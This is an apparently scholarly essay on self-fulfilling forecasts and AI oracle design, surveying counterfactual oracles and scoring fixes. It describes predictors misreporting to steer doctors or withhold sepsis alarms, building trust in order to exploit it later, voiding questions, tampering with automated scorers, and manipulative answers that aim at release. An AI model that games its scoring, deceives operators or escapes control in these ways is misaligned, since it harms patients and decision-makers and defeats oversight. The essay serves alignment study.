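In all these experiments, some part of the training process rewarded steering. Hudson also lists ways that a predictor might steer without a gradient that rewards it. One is internal search, in which a model compares possible reports and chooses the one with the best expected score. Its developers might build it to do this, or it might learn to search in order to answer hard questions. Such a model could report 1 for its first fundraising drive without any practice at influencing donors. Hubinger and colleagues expect such a predictor to favour highly overdetermined outcomes, which would come about in many different ways, because these are the easiest to predict.

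John_Maxwell replies that the training algorithm searches for a low loss, but the model it produces doesn't necessarily do so. He imagines a stock analyst who thinks a company's shares will still be overvalued in a month. Before publishing a column saying so, the analyst realises that it could cause a sell-off that makes the forecast wrong, and looks for a column that would stay true after people read it. There is no reason for a model that simply turns data into forecasts to add this search, and its own forecast can't be part of its data because it hasn't made the forecast yet.

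Evan Hubinger objected in the comments on Maxwell's post that training favours simple models. If the data contain enough information about the predictor, the model needs some representation of how that predictor works. The simplest model would use its own prediction machinery as that representation instead of storing a separate one, and so would, in effect, recognise itself. Maxwell answered that a compression program doesn't compress its own source code unusually well just because it runs that code.

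Even if Hubinger is right, self-knowledge isn't enough to produce steering. A model that knows how donors will respond to its forecast can use this to make the correct report of 0.5. To report 1, it must also choose reports for their expected score. Supervised training on published forecasts works against that choice, because a report of 1 leads to success only 90% of the time, so the average update lowers the report.

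That correction stops when training stops, and it can't prevent a model from choosing among several honest reports. In the bank-run example, a searching model could always pick 10% over 60%, and the average supervised update would still be zero.

### What would a model trained on the past do when people read its forecasts?

A model trained only on historical data has never influenced the events it was scored on. Hubinger and colleagues point out that such data don't reward the model for taking its influence into account. The data don't penalise this either, because they contain no case where the model's forecast should have changed the result but didn't. They may also include examples of people reasoning about the effects of predictions, which the model could learn to imitate.

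In the earlier election example, the candidate has a 90% chance of winning if nobody publishes a forecast. A model that doesn't account for its influence will report 90%. One that picks the forecast that will be correct after publication will report 78%, and one that picks the forecast that minimises its loss will report 70%. All three could have made identical forecasts throughout training, so the developers can't tell from past scores which one they have.

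Lukas Finnveden, who disagreed with Maxwell about live training, accepted that a model trained on data it can't affect, and then frozen, probably won't search for self-fulfilling forecasts. Another reason to doubt that it would steer is that imitating a careful forecaster who allows for the effects of publication would lead it to 78%. It would move from there to 70% only if it had adopted low loss as its goal, and nothing in historical data favours that goal over being correct. This doesn't rule out steering, and publishing test forecasts on questions that readers can affect would be a more direct way to check for it.

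### Learning without gradients

Developers might also train powerful predictors without gradient descent. Finnveden suggested a process that makes a random change to the model after each prediction, with larger changes for larger errors. He expected it to produce a model that searches for self-fulfilling forecasts. In the fundraising drive, however, it would tend to move away from the only correct forecast. If the report takes small random steps in proportion to its distance from the outcome, it spends about two and a half times as long near 0 as near 0.5, and the same is true near 1. This happens because the reports move less when errors are small, and it doesn't require the process to compare reports or represent donors.

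Maxwell thought this process sounded much like gradient descent, but Finnveden pointed out that its changes don't follow the gradient. Maxwell replied that the broader idea, scoring a predictor on what happens after its live forecasts, is closer to reinforcement learning than to the supervised systems he had in mind. Population-based training is also an unusually strong form of selection because it repeatedly copies whole models, not just their settings, within one training run. Most methods for tuning settings have less control over what a model learns, so Krueger and colleagues' results probably overstate the risk from routine tuning.

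Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter on Maxwell's post, described a learner that drifts towards predictable events even though it assumes that it has no influence. In each round it predicts either A or B. A happens 99% of the time when it predicts A, and B always happens when it predicts B. The learner uses Bayesian inference to estimate a single fixed probability of A, and predicts A with that probability. B happens slightly more often than the learner predicts it, so its estimate for B rises, and in the limit it predicts B every time.

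Kosoy's proof concerns what happens eventually, which could take a very long time. A learner that starts with no preference between probabilities needs about 2¹⁰⁰ times as many rounds as it has already played to halve its share of A predictions. If A came true only half the time after the learner predicted it, the learner would need only four times as many.

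## What changes when people act on a forecast before it is scored?

A predictor that has never learned to steer events can still change one if someone uses its forecast to make a decision. The forecast is scored only after that decision has affected the outcome. Some decisions lead to outcomes that are easier to predict than others, so the predictor can gain if its forecast changes what that person decides.

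### Steering a doctor towards the predictable treatment

Suppose treatment A cures 60% of patients with some illness and treatment B cures 5%. A doctor asks a predictor how likely each treatment is to cure a patient, then gives the one with the higher forecast. The doctor scores the predictor only on its forecast for that treatment, since nobody finds out what the other would have done.

If the predictor reports 60% for A and 5% for B, the doctor gives A, and the expected quadratic loss is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If it reports 4% for A and 5% for B, the doctor gives B, and the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The misreport cuts the loss by four-fifths, but it also cuts the number of patients cured from 60 in every hundred to 5.

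Auditors checking the predictor's record would find nothing wrong, because its forecasts for B are correct and its false forecast is about A, which no patient receives. Overrating B would be a much worse strategy. The predictor would have to report more than 60% for B to exceed an honest forecast for A, and its expected loss would then be at least 0.35.

The predictor's incentives don't always conflict with the doctor's. An honest forecast has a lower expected loss the further the cure rate is from one half. If the best treatment cures 60% of patients, the predictor gains only by steering the doctor to one that cures fewer than 40%. But if the best treatment cures fewer than half, as with many serious illnesses, the predictor gains by steering the doctor to any worse treatment.

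Boeken and colleagues describe the same problem with traffic forecasts. If jams on Route A are hard to predict, a forecaster can announce a terrible jam there and send drivers to Route B, where traffic is easier to forecast, and nobody learns whether Route A would have jammed without the announcement.

Hudson states the conflict of interest formally and credits the proof to Othman and Sandholm, who published it in 2010. In the proof, a decision-maker consults a single predictor and always takes the action whose forecast looks best. The scoring rule is symmetric, meaning it favours no outcome over another, so correctly forecasting a cure scores no higher than correctly forecasting a death. No such rule can ensure that the predictor does strictly best by being honest about the chosen action, gains nothing by lying about the others, and leads the decision-maker to the best action, whatever the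 true probabilities are. Hudson's remedy is to have predictors compete, with each scored on its lead over the others.

### Other ways to get an honest comparison

The doctor could sometimes give the less promising treatment at random. Boeken and colleagues discuss a 2011 proposal of this kind by Chen and others, which divides each loss by the probability of the treatment the patient received. If the doctor gives the less promising treatment to one patient in ten, a loss on that treatment counts ten times. On average, the predictor's loss is then its full loss on A plus its full loss on B, whichever treatment the doctor favours. That total is 0.29 if the predictor reports honestly and 0.60 if it lies about A.

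With this protection, between five and six fewer patients per hundred are cured. Without the reweighting, the doctor would have to give the less promising treatment to about a third of patients before honesty became the predictor's best strategy. Hudson objects that people often can't commit to randomly taking a very bad action, and that very small probabilities require very large amounts of data.

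Another approach is to reward the predictor for cures as well as accuracy. Boeken and colleagues show that this works if the accuracy bonus is smaller than the gap in value between the two actions. Suppose the predictor earns one point for a cure and up to half a point for accuracy. It then earns 0.98 points on average if it is honest and 0.53 if it steers the doctor to B. But somebody has to put a value on every outcome, which is harder when side effects and quality of life also count. Hudson adds that an outcome may change what the decision-maker values, or how well they can report it.

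Boeken and colleagues also propose removing the event's own uncertainty from the loss, which leaves only the error in the report. If n patients received the same treatment with the same forecast f, and a share s of them recovered, the estimated error is

(s − f)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

The subtracted term corrects for chance variation in s. An honest forecast has an average error of zero under either treatment, so the predictor no longer gains by steering the doctor to B, though it still loses nothing by lying about A. In the fundraising drive, the same rule would make the honest report of 0.5 the best one. But the method needs at least two comparable cases, and many important events happen only once.

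### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Influencing a decision can also lower a predictor's score. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that monitors hospital patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and predicts whether their blood pressure will fall dangerously within six hours. When the program raises an alarm, staff give fluids and a steroid. If the treatment works, blood pressure holds steady and the alarm looks like a mistake.

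Suppose a patient has a 90% chance of such a fall without treatment and a 5% chance with it. The program can report 90%, which raises an alarm, or 10%, which does not.

| Report | Response | Chance of a fall | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Staff treat the patient | 5% | 0.77 |
| 10% | Staff do nothing | 90% | 0.73 |
| 90% | Staff ignore the alarm | 90% | 0.09 |

The alarm that probably saves the patient has the highest loss, slightly higher than false reassurance. The program scores best when it raises the alarm and nobody acts, so it would gain by putting its forecast where staff won't see it, or by raising the alarm too late for treatment to help. Even if the program never learns to do this, its score may mislead its operators. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that the models that prompt the most successful interventions may appear the least accurate, and that clinicians may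 stop trusting them.

The economist Alex Tabarrok describes the political version in *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025), on the blog Marginal Revolution: "the more the prophet is believed beforehand, the less they are credited afterward". The harm predicted in the ozone warnings of the 1980s didn't arrive, partly because governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut the chemicals responsible. A critic of Tabarrok's work on pandemics nonetheless cited those warnings as an example of exaggeration.

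*Capital Markets and Oracles* (Levmore, 2026) applies this "predictor's dilemma" to investors. Markets rarely respond to one fund manager, but they do respond to someone as admired as Warren Buffett. If Buffett buys a share, others follow and the price rises, at least for a while. Levmore argues that a negative prediction can instead undermine itself. Suppose Buffett says that private equity, which invests in companies outside the stock market, is overvalued. Some investors withdraw, and private equity firms can then afford only their best prospects. A firm with ten prospects, expected to return 12%, 11% and so on down to 3%, would average 7.5% if it could fund them all and 10% if it could fund only the top five. The higher return would make Buffett's prediction seem wrong.

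The Buffett example is a thought experiment, and Levmore doubts that anyone could isolate the effect in real data. Whether higher returns would refute Buffett's forecast also depends on what he predicted. If he predicted that private equity would do badly with the money it had at the time, a rise in returns after much of that money left would not refute the forecast.

Levmore is also unsure that the dilemma leads to too few precautions. A politician who urges rearmament may provoke an enemy into arming, and then look wise for having seen the threat. A teacher whose warning of failure makes a student work harder may get thanks instead of blame. Levmore expects investors to learn the pattern eventually because markets give them repeated chances, but disasters are too rare for voters to learn the same way.

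### Scoring the warning together with the response

Levmore's teacher can avoid this problem by predicting that the student will pass with three hours of study a day. Boeken and colleagues apply the same solution to Covid-19. In their simplified example, a forecast of many cases leads to social distancing, which keeps cases low, while a forecast of few cases leads to no distancing and many cases, so neither forecast can be correct. But a forecaster can correctly say that there will be many cases without distancing and few with it, and this stays true whichever policy the government chooses.

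A scorer can then compare the outcome with the forecast for the response people chose. In the sepsis example, the program would report a 90% risk without treatment and a 5% risk with it. If staff treat the patient, the scorer uses the 5% forecast, so the expected loss drops from 0.77 to 0.0475 and the program no longer gains by withholding a warning.

The program may instead gain by exaggerating a risk. Suppose another patient has a 30% risk without treatment and a 5% risk with it. Because overusing antibiotics is also harmful, staff treat only when the untreated risk is above 50%. If the program reports honestly, the patient goes untreated and its expected loss is 0.21. If it reports an untreated risk of 60%, staff treat the patient and its expected loss falls to 0.0475. Nobody can check the 60%, because nobody sees what would have happened without treatment. Making forecasts conditional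 on the response fixes the scoring of warnings, but it brings back the problem of the two treatments.

The condition also has to be detailed enough. In Hudson's example, a diner asks for predictions about restaurants without saying which dish they would order. The predictor could still steer the diner to a cheap dish by predicting that they won't enjoy the meal.

Hospitals also face a statistical difficulty. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) discusses TREWS, a sepsis warning system that estimates the risk of septic shock under standard care alone. The paper proposes conditional performance measures and shows that they don't depend on how likely staff are to treat each patient, as long as either of two "ignorability" conditions holds. Broadly, ignorability means that the decision to treat gives no information about a patient's risk beyond the recorded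 data. It fails if nurses withhold treatment from patients who look well in ways the records miss. The untreated patients will then do better than the system predicted, even if its forecasts were right for patients in general.

*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) describes a similar bias in forecasts of which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Patients with high predicted risks get more follow-up care, so ordinary accuracy measures mislead unless analysts adjust for who received it. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomly assigning whole hospital units to use a model or not, and comparing patient outcomes. This measures whether the model helps, which its accuracy score can't do, but such trials are slow and expensive.

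### Questions that are safe to ask when people will read the answer

Some questions avoid these problems because nobody can change the answer. Balcarcel and colleagues borrow the historian Yuval Noah Harari's distinction between systems that predictions don't affect, such as the weather, and systems that react to predictions, such as the oil price. A hurricane can raise both kinds of question. Forecasting where it will land doesn't change its path, but a forecast of how many people it will kill may persuade some residents to leave.

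Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose answers don't depend on being known. They also allow a broader class, which they call "top answer preserving". The oracle picks from a fixed list of answers that includes a blank. A question is top answer preserving if the same answer would earn the most reward whether the oracle stays silent or people read its answer. The answer may change the world, as long as it doesn't change which answer earns the most.

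Suppose an oracle is asked which of five companies' shares will rise most next week. It gets a reward of 1 for naming the best performer, 0 for the worst, and evenly spaced rewards in between. Without a forecast, the leader would rise by 8% and the runner-up by 5%. If readers' purchases add two percentage points to the named company's gain, naming the runner-up lifts its gain only to 7%, so the leader is still the best answer. But if the purchases add four points, naming the runner-up lifts its gain to 9%, ahead of the leader. Either answer would then earn the full reward, so the oracle can decide which of the two companies wins.

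Whether a question is safe can depend on how precise an answer it asks for. A fundraising drive might have an 80% chance of success if nobody hears a forecast, 95% if the oracle says yes and 60% if it says no. Yes is the best answer whether or not people hear the forecast, so the question is top answer preserving. If the operators ask for a probability instead, and the chance of success rises in a straight line from 60% to 95% as the report rises from 0 to 1, the honest report is about 92%, but a report of 100% has the lowest quadratic loss. To know that the yes-or-no question is safe, the operators still need a rough idea of how strongly people will respond.

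Armstrong and O'Rourke's "low-bandwidth oracle" can only choose from a list of short answers that its operators believe are harmless. They designed the list mainly to stop an oracle from persuading people to release it. A company's name contains no argument for release, but it can still move the company's share price, so the list does not make a self-fulfilling question safe.

Some useful questions, such as which research project to fund, have no obvious right answer to score against. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the oracle's choice along with another project picked at random, then rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice turns out. The funder then sees what happens under an alternative, and the oracle gains nothing by recommending a project that is sure to fail.

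The design also requires the operators to settle the reward for each answer before asking the next question, and later events must not affect that reward. Otherwise, the oracle could spread a dangerous message over several harmless-looking answers. Using two oracles carries the same risk. If each supplies five bits, together they can choose among 1,024 answers instead of 32, but if nobody can check the first half before receiving the second, each oracle could contribute half of a message that neither could send alone.

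### Reward summed over many forecasts

A predictor rewarded for its total score can also gain by building trust before it steers outcomes. Suppose it forecasts a small fundraising drive and then a large one. If it forecasts that the small drive will succeed with probability p, the actual probability is f(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p. An honest forecast has an expected loss of 0.222, while the best misreport has an expected loss of 0.200. For the large drive, f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p if donors trust the predictor. If they caught it misreporting earlier, they ignore it, and the drive has an even chance of success.

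If the predictor is rewarded for one question at a time, it misreports on the small drive, which lowers its loss there from 0.222 to 0.200. It then has no reputation left and loses 0.25 on the large drive, for a total loss of 0.450. If it is rewarded for the total, it reports honestly on the small drive and loses 0.222, then reports 1 on the large drive and loses 0.10, for a total loss of 0.322. An operator who tested the predictor on small drives under this second reward would see only honest reports.

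Economists have studied this pattern in people. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser gains by giving accurate information for a while and, under some conditions, by later exploiting the trust this earns. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) summarise later research as showing that advisers usually build trust before exploiting it, which then destroys the trust. The prospect of future business can also keep an adviser reliable without a contract, so a long horizon doesn't always make a predictor less reliable.

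An adviser may be able to manipulate events without losing its reputation. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, show that when honest advisers are sometimes wrong, a dishonest one can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out. Stating forecasts as probabilities can also make manipulation harder to detect. On large drives, a predictor that reports 100% is exposed the first time a drive fails. If it reports 95%, the chance of success is 86%, and donors would need about 60 drives to detect the difference at two standard errors. Reporting 95% instead of 100% raises the predictor's expected loss only from 0.10 to 0.13.

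The advisers in these models wanted money or influence, whereas a predictor rewarded for accuracy gains from trust only if being believed makes events more predictable. Being believed is a disadvantage for the sepsis program when it is scored in the ordinary way. Raising a false alarm for a patient with a 5% risk would add about 0.72 to its loss. But if the false alarm led staff to ignore later ones, each later patient at 90% risk would add 0.09 to its loss instead of at least 0.73. A program rewarded for its total score would make up for the false alarm after two such patients.

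## Does scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads remove the incentive?

The sepsis program loses points for a good warning because staff act on it before anyone scores it. If its score came only from forecasts that nobody saw, it would gain nothing by withholding or exaggerating a warning. Armstrong and O'Rourke built the counterfactual oracle on this idea. The design removes the reward for influencing events through readers, as long as hiding an answer prevents it from affecting events.

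### A random draw decides who sees the answer

The operators ask the oracle about something that a machine can look up later, such as a company's profit next quarter. After the oracle answers, a random draw that it can't predict decides whether anyone will read the answer. Usually the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before the operators read its answer. Perhaps one time in a hundred, the draw triggers an "erasure", and no person ever sees the answer. Instead, an automatic system stores it, waits for the profit figure from a source the operators chose beforehand, and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule.

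Call the erasure E, its probability ε, the quantity in question F and the answer o. If S(F, o) is the score, then

expected reward = ε × (average of S(F, o) when E happens) + (1 − ε) × 0.

The second part is zero whatever the answer, and ε shrinks the first part without changing which answer maximises it. The best answer is therefore the one with the highest average score when E happens. In those cases nobody reads o, so o can't affect F, and under a proper score the oracle does best by honestly reporting the expected value of F given E. For a yes-or-no event, this is the event's probability when nobody reads the forecast.

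In the fundraising drive, a public report of 1 still raises the chance of success from 50% to 90%, but the oracle earns nothing from it. When the draw hides the report, the drive keeps its even chance, so a report of 1 has an expected loss of 0.50 and a report of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. The donors' response, f, doesn't enter the calculation. (A predictor that could influence the draw might prefer one result to the other, which is a separate problem.)

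### What the operators can ask

The operators can ask the oracle several questions at once and add up the scores. They can also ask which outcome is most likely and how likely it is, but then they have to choose the score carefully. Suppose three candidates have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%. Let o be the probability the oracle reports for the candidate it names, and let F be 1 if that candidate wins and 0 otherwise. Under the negative of the quadratic loss, −(F − o)², honest reports on the three candidates score −0.25, −0.21 and −0.16 on average, so the oracle would name the least likely winner, whose result is the easiest to predict. Armstrong and O'Rourke's method therefore needs a score whose expected value rises with the probability. One example is 2Fo − o², which gives averages of 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, so the oracle names the favourite.

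A question about an action works only if someone takes that action when the answer is erased unread. Operators learn nothing from asking whether a treatment will work unless they test the treatment whenever the answer is erased. Armstrong's post *Contest: $1,000 for good questions to ask to an Oracle AI* (2019) applies this to research funding. The funder commits to picking two teams at random after an erasure, funding both for a year and comparing their results. The oracle can then predict which team will outperform the others most consistently.

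### An answer about a world that never heard it

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on 26 fictional companies. With no published forecast, the first company makes a profit of 25, the second 24, and so on down to 0. A published forecast changes a company's profit to 70% of this base profit plus 60% of the forecast. A small neural network forecast each company's profit and learned only from the hidden forecasts. Its squared error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

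For a company with a base profit of 6, the trained network forecasts 6, and publishing that forecast makes the actual profit 7.8. Operators who know this can't correct the error by announcing 7.8 instead, because the profit would then be 8.88. The only forecast that would be correct after publication is 10.5. Across all 26 companies, the published forecasts fall short of the actual profit by 30% of the base profit, which gives an average squared error of about 19.

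The experiment doesn't test whether the design removes an incentive to misreport, because there was no such incentive with these companies. Their profits follow the formula exactly, with no randomness, so even a predictor scored on forecasts that people read could reach zero loss by forecasting 10.5. The experiment does illustrate a drawback of the design, which is that the oracle's answer describes a world in which it never gave that answer. As Armstrong puts it in *Contest*, "it's about another world, that we don't inhabit". In the election where a confident forecast keeps supporters at home, the oracle would report a 90% chance for the candidate, and publishing this would cut that chance to about 64%.

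When people ask for a warning, they often want to know what would happen without the forecast. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, points out that someone who asks about future risks hopes the answer will keep them from happening. But to score the sepsis program this way, the hospital would have to withhold the alarm for some patients at random, and staff might then miss the danger.

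Even an accurate forecast of what would happen if nobody read it can do harm. One entry in Armstrong's contest proposed asking the oracle for the message its users would send back to themselves after a week without an answer from it. The entrant then realised that if a hostile AI took over during that week, it could write the message. If users relayed messages from each week to the one before, they could even receive a message from an AI that took over much later. The entrant later proposed that after an erasure, users should stop consulting oracles for as long as the forecast period lasts. This would prevent messages from being relayed across several periods, but a hostile AI that took over within one period could still send a message back to the start of it.

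### Other answers that people still read

Hiding one oracle's answer doesn't hide the others'. When two companies' oracles each account for the effect of the other's published forecast, as in the earlier semiconductor example, their answers can converge on a fixed point. The companies could agree to use a single random draw to decide whether to hide both answers. If each instead hid 1% of its answers independently, both answers would be hidden for only about one question in 10,000.

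Hudson and Treutlein consider asking the oracle about a world in which it doesn't exist, but people there would probably build another oracle and ask it the same question. Asking about a world where nobody could build one avoids this problem, but that world would be a poor guide to matters such as AI policy in ours, and no random draw can produce training examples from it. Hudson and Treutlein also suggest replacing the oracle's answer with that of a simpler predictor that always gives the same probabilities, so that people in the imagined world have something to read.

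Operators can also defeat the design by asking a second oracle when the first one's answer is hidden, which Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid. Suppose the operators in the election example hide 1% of answers and always ask a second oracle when the first answer is hidden. The second oracle is scored only when its own answer is hidden too, so it reports 90%, the candidate's chance if no forecast is published. Publishing that report cuts the chance to 64%. The first oracle's score therefore comes almost entirely from elections in which voters read a forecast of 90%, and its best report is about 65%. That report is far from the candidate's actual chance, which is 90% if no forecast is published and about 87% if the 65% forecast is published.

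The problem is worse if the same model answers both times, as it would if operators rephrased a hidden question until they got an answer they could read. A model that habitually reports 1 on fundraising drives would probably report 1 to the rephrased question too. Donors would read that second answer and the drive would succeed 90% of the time, so the hidden report of 1 would have an expected loss of 0.10 instead of 0.50. Training on hidden reports would then reward steering again.

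In the comments on *Oracle paper*, where Armstrong announced the design, a reader proposed that the oracle should assume all its future answers will be hidden too, which would make asking again harmless. Armstrong replied that its answers would then describe a world in which someone keeps asking and never gets a reply, which would probably make the questioner behave very oddly. If 1% of answers are erased, five erasures in a row happen once in ten billion times. Armstrong preferred to limit repeat questions.

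### Could the oracle tamper with its score?

The proof assumes that the oracle can't manipulate the automatic scorer. In the comments on Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles*, AI safety researcher Alex Turner objected that the scorer is a physical machine, so making it hard to hack is as difficult as containing a capable system. Dai had originally written that tampering couldn't happen if the scorer only measured the distance between two stored numbers. After this exchange, Dai argued only that this design would make tampering much less likely.

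Scoring more complex answers requires a more complex scorer. In another contest entry, the oracle would predict the best future posts on a research forum, and a machine-learning model would score how closely its text resembled the real posts. The entrant noted that the oracle might produce text that exploits a weakness in the scoring model.

Paul Christiano replied to Dai that gradient descent wouldn't train the oracle to tamper, so the concern was what goal a trained model might end up with. Dai explained that a model that minimises the true distance between its answer and the outcome behaves like one that minimises the number the scorer records, until one of them gets a chance to corrupt the record. Dai then noticed that even the first model might try to change the outcome to match its answer. The operators need a model that minimises the distance while treating the outcome as beyond its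 influence, even when it isn't. Dai called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and doubted that training would reliably produce one.

### Goals that outlast the question

Another reader of *Oracle paper* imagined an oracle that answers every question with the same manipulative message. However often the draw hides the message, someone eventually reads it and acts in the oracle's favour. Armstrong answered that the reward covers a single question. If someone is going to read the answer, the oracle's episode ends before they do, so nothing that happens afterwards can add to its reward. The reader objected that this just assumed good behaviour. Armstrong replied that the designers write the reward, so they can define it for a single question and train the oracle one question at a time.

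That answers the objection for an oracle that maximises the reward its designers wrote. In the discussion of *Counterfactual Oracles*, Evan Hubinger described two ways a trained model could end up with longer-term goals. Training might reward them, as population-based training does, or a model might acquire them without being rewarded for them because they are simpler or easier to find. Dai thought the second unlikely for a model that learns by gradient descent on one question at a time, since giving up accuracy now to gain it later raises the current loss. Hubinger was less reassured, because a system that plans over several steps within an episode may keep planning past the episode's end.

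Another comment on *Oracle paper* raises a problem that remains even if the oracle's goal doesn't extend past the current question. Similar oracles are likely to reason alike, so if this one gives a manipulative answer, that is evidence that earlier ones did too. One of them may already have escaped and be about to release the rest. An oracle that chooses answers for what they suggest about the world, as well as for what they cause, might therefore favor the manipulative answer. This requires a very capable system with an unusual way of making decisions, so it matters much less for today's forecasting models than a rephrased question does.

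### Few outcomes to learn from

Hudson and Treutlein note that learning only from hidden answers is slow and expensive. By the two-standard-error test, it takes about 16 hidden fundraising drives to tell a predictor that reports 0.5 from one that reports 1. If operators hide 1% of forecasts, that means about 1,600 drives in total. Telling a report of 90% from one of 78% in the election takes about 100 hidden forecasts, or about 10,000 elections at the same rate. Hiding more answers speeds up learning but leaves users without a forecast more often.

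The draw that selects which answers to hide has to include important questions, though operators will be tempted to hide only the answers they can spare. If the predictor can tell which questions are important, it can learn to behave differently on those, and operators won't be able to detect this from hidden answers to the other questions.

Holtman's version avoids hiding real answers. The oracle uses a learned model of the world to simulate its users seeing a blank screen, finds the answer that would be most accurate in that case, and shows that answer to its real users. But the records contain no blank screens to learn from. Holtman regards Armstrong and O'Rourke's erasures as a form of exploration that supplies the missing data. A cleverer learning system might instead use past occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, which told them as little about the current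 one as a blank screen would.

### Would training produce such an oracle?

Christiano objected to the contest's framing of the problem. A trained model might manipulate events even if manipulation earns no reward, because the model may not be trying to maximise reward at all. Christiano wanted arguments about which models a training process would select.

Random hiding does fairly well by that standard. Scores on hidden live forecasts would show whether a model reports 90%, 78% or 70% for the election, which scores on historical data alone can't show. Nothing in the model's input shows whether the draw will hide its answer, so it must give the same answer either way. When the answer is hidden, the candidate's chance is 90%, so reporting 78% adds 0.014 to the expected loss and reporting 70% adds 0.04. Training therefore discourages the model from allowing for readers' reactions and from exploiting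 them. It can't correct a model that behaves well on every hidden question but would tamper with the scorer given the chance.

### Never train on a forecast that someone saw first

Christiano also asked Armstrong whether the design needed a reward function, and Armstrong concluded that an ordinary sequence predictor would work. The predictor reads a history with a special mark wherever an erasure happened, and predicts what comes next as if the mark had just appeared. Its operators can also ask for a prediction without the mark. The difference between the two predictions estimates how much publication affects the outcome. In the election, the two predictions would be 90% and 78%.

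Dai reduces the design to supervised learning on live questions, with a random draw choosing which questions to train on. In practice, this means never training on a forecast that anyone saw before its outcome, including forecasts read only by other models or by software that acts on them.

Supervised updates already leave out the influence term, but scoring only unread forecasts still helps. It prevents false patterns, such as the bank runs that seemed to depend on the date, because unread forecasts can't create the evidence that appears to confirm them. It also protects developers who later switch to reward-based training.

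A company that hasn't released its model can follow the rule by sealing every forecast, so it doesn't need to choose which ones to seal at random. Once people use the model, the questions it gets may change, and forecasts from a separate test may no longer resemble the ones that matter. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano therefore recommends choosing training examples at random from real use, after the system has answered.

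The rule can also apply to decisions outside training. A customer could seal a random tenth of each vendor's forecasts until the outcomes are known, and use only those to decide which contracts to renew. A vendor that always reports 1 for fundraising drives would then have an expected loss of 0.50, compared with 0.25 for a vendor that reports 0.5, provided neither vendor publishes its sealed forecasts.

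## Can a predictor gain by keeping the outcome from being recorded?

Sealing a vendor's forecasts until the outcomes are known helps only if the outcomes become known. Sometimes they don't, because organisers call off a fundraising drive, a company doesn't publish its accounts, or a question is too vague to settle. A question that never gets a recorded outcome is void. Whether a predictor gains from a void question depends on what it receives instead of a score.

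### The payoff for an unscored forecast

Let s be the chance that a question gets an outcome, and let c be the default payoff, which the predictor receives if it doesn't. Then

expected reward = s × (expected score) + (1 − s) × c.

If the score is the negative of the Brier loss, a predictor that honestly reports a probability p for an event has an expected score of −p(1 − p). If c is 0, the predictor gains p(1 − p) on average when the question becomes void. This gain is 0.25 at even odds and falls to 0 as the predictor becomes certain of the outcome. If c is −1, the worst possible score, the predictor's expected score is at least 0.75 higher when the question resolves than when it becomes void.

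For any c, the gain from a void question is c + p(1 − p).

| Predictor's belief | c = 0 | c = −0.16 | c = −0.25 | c = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 | −0.75 |
| 20% or 80% | 0.16 | 0 | −0.09 | −0.84 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.09 | −0.07 | −0.16 | −0.91 |
| 0% or 100% | 0 | −0.16 | −0.25 | −1 |

Because p(1 − p) varies with p, no constant payoff c for a void question is neutral for every belief. A payoff of −0.25 is the smallest penalty that ensures no honest predictor gains from a void question. But it gives the predictor a reason to force a result, perhaps by urging a hospital to finish a trial it should stop.

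Suppose the organisers of the fundraising drive cancel it if the forecast is below 20%. If c = 0, a report of 10% leads to cancellation and a score of 0. That is better than the −0.10 the predictor would expect from reporting 1, and nobody finds out that the report was wrong. If c = −0.25, cancellation gives a lower score than reporting 1, so the predictor goes back to steering the drive towards success.

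Even a little influence over whether an outcome exists can be valuable. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026), a theoretical study of how to pay advisers whose reports affect decisions, gives an example in which an adviser can raise the chance of an even-odds event by ε. Under the Brier score the adviser gains only ε², so raising the chance by one percentage point gains 0.0001. With c = 0, raising the chance that the question is void by one point gains 0.0025, 25 times as much. For events with a chance below about 38% or above about 62%, however, the adviser gains more by shifting the chance of the event itself by one point.

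Many scorers report an average over the resolved questions, which has the same effect as setting c to the average score on those questions. Suppose a predictor honestly forecasts five events at 50% and five at 90%. Its average expected loss is 0.17. If the five 50% questions become void, the average falls to 0.09, although the predictor knows no more than before.

### Matching the payoff to the predictor's belief

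The neutral payoff is −p(1 − p), the score that the predictor would have expected. But the scorer doesn't know p, only the predictor's report, q. Paying −q(1 − q) tempts the predictor to overstate its confidence, because a bolder report earns more whenever a question becomes void. If s is above one half, the best report is

q = (2sp − (1 − s)) / (4s − 2),

or the nearer of 0 and 1 if this falls outside that range. A predictor that believes 70% reports 72.5% if a tenth of questions become void, and 85% if three-tenths do. If half or more become void, it reports 100%. And a predictor that can void the question itself can report 100%, make sure no outcome appears, and get a payoff of 0.

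Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) face the same difficulty in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, where they look for ways to change an agent's reward without giving the agent a reason to cause or prevent the change. One method compensates the agent for the reward it would otherwise have expected. If the agent's beliefs about the world are wrong, the designers still have to base the compensation on those beliefs. For a forecaster, that means using p, which the designers can't see.

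Exact compensation has another weakness. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers similar compensation for an agent that people may want to shut down, and finds it brittle. A slight disadvantage to one option can decide what the agent does, and if the agent is perfectly indifferent, its choice is often undefined. Similarly, a predictor that receives a score of exactly −p(1 − p) when a question is voided has no reason either to void it or to avoid voiding it.

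A scorer could instead base the payoff for a void question on another forecaster's estimate, so that the predictor can't raise it by exaggerating. If the other forecaster says 60% and the predictor believes 90%, the payoff is −0.24, but the predictor expects to score −0.09 if the question resolves, so it gains from resolution. If the predictor were less certain than the other forecaster, it would gain from the question being void.

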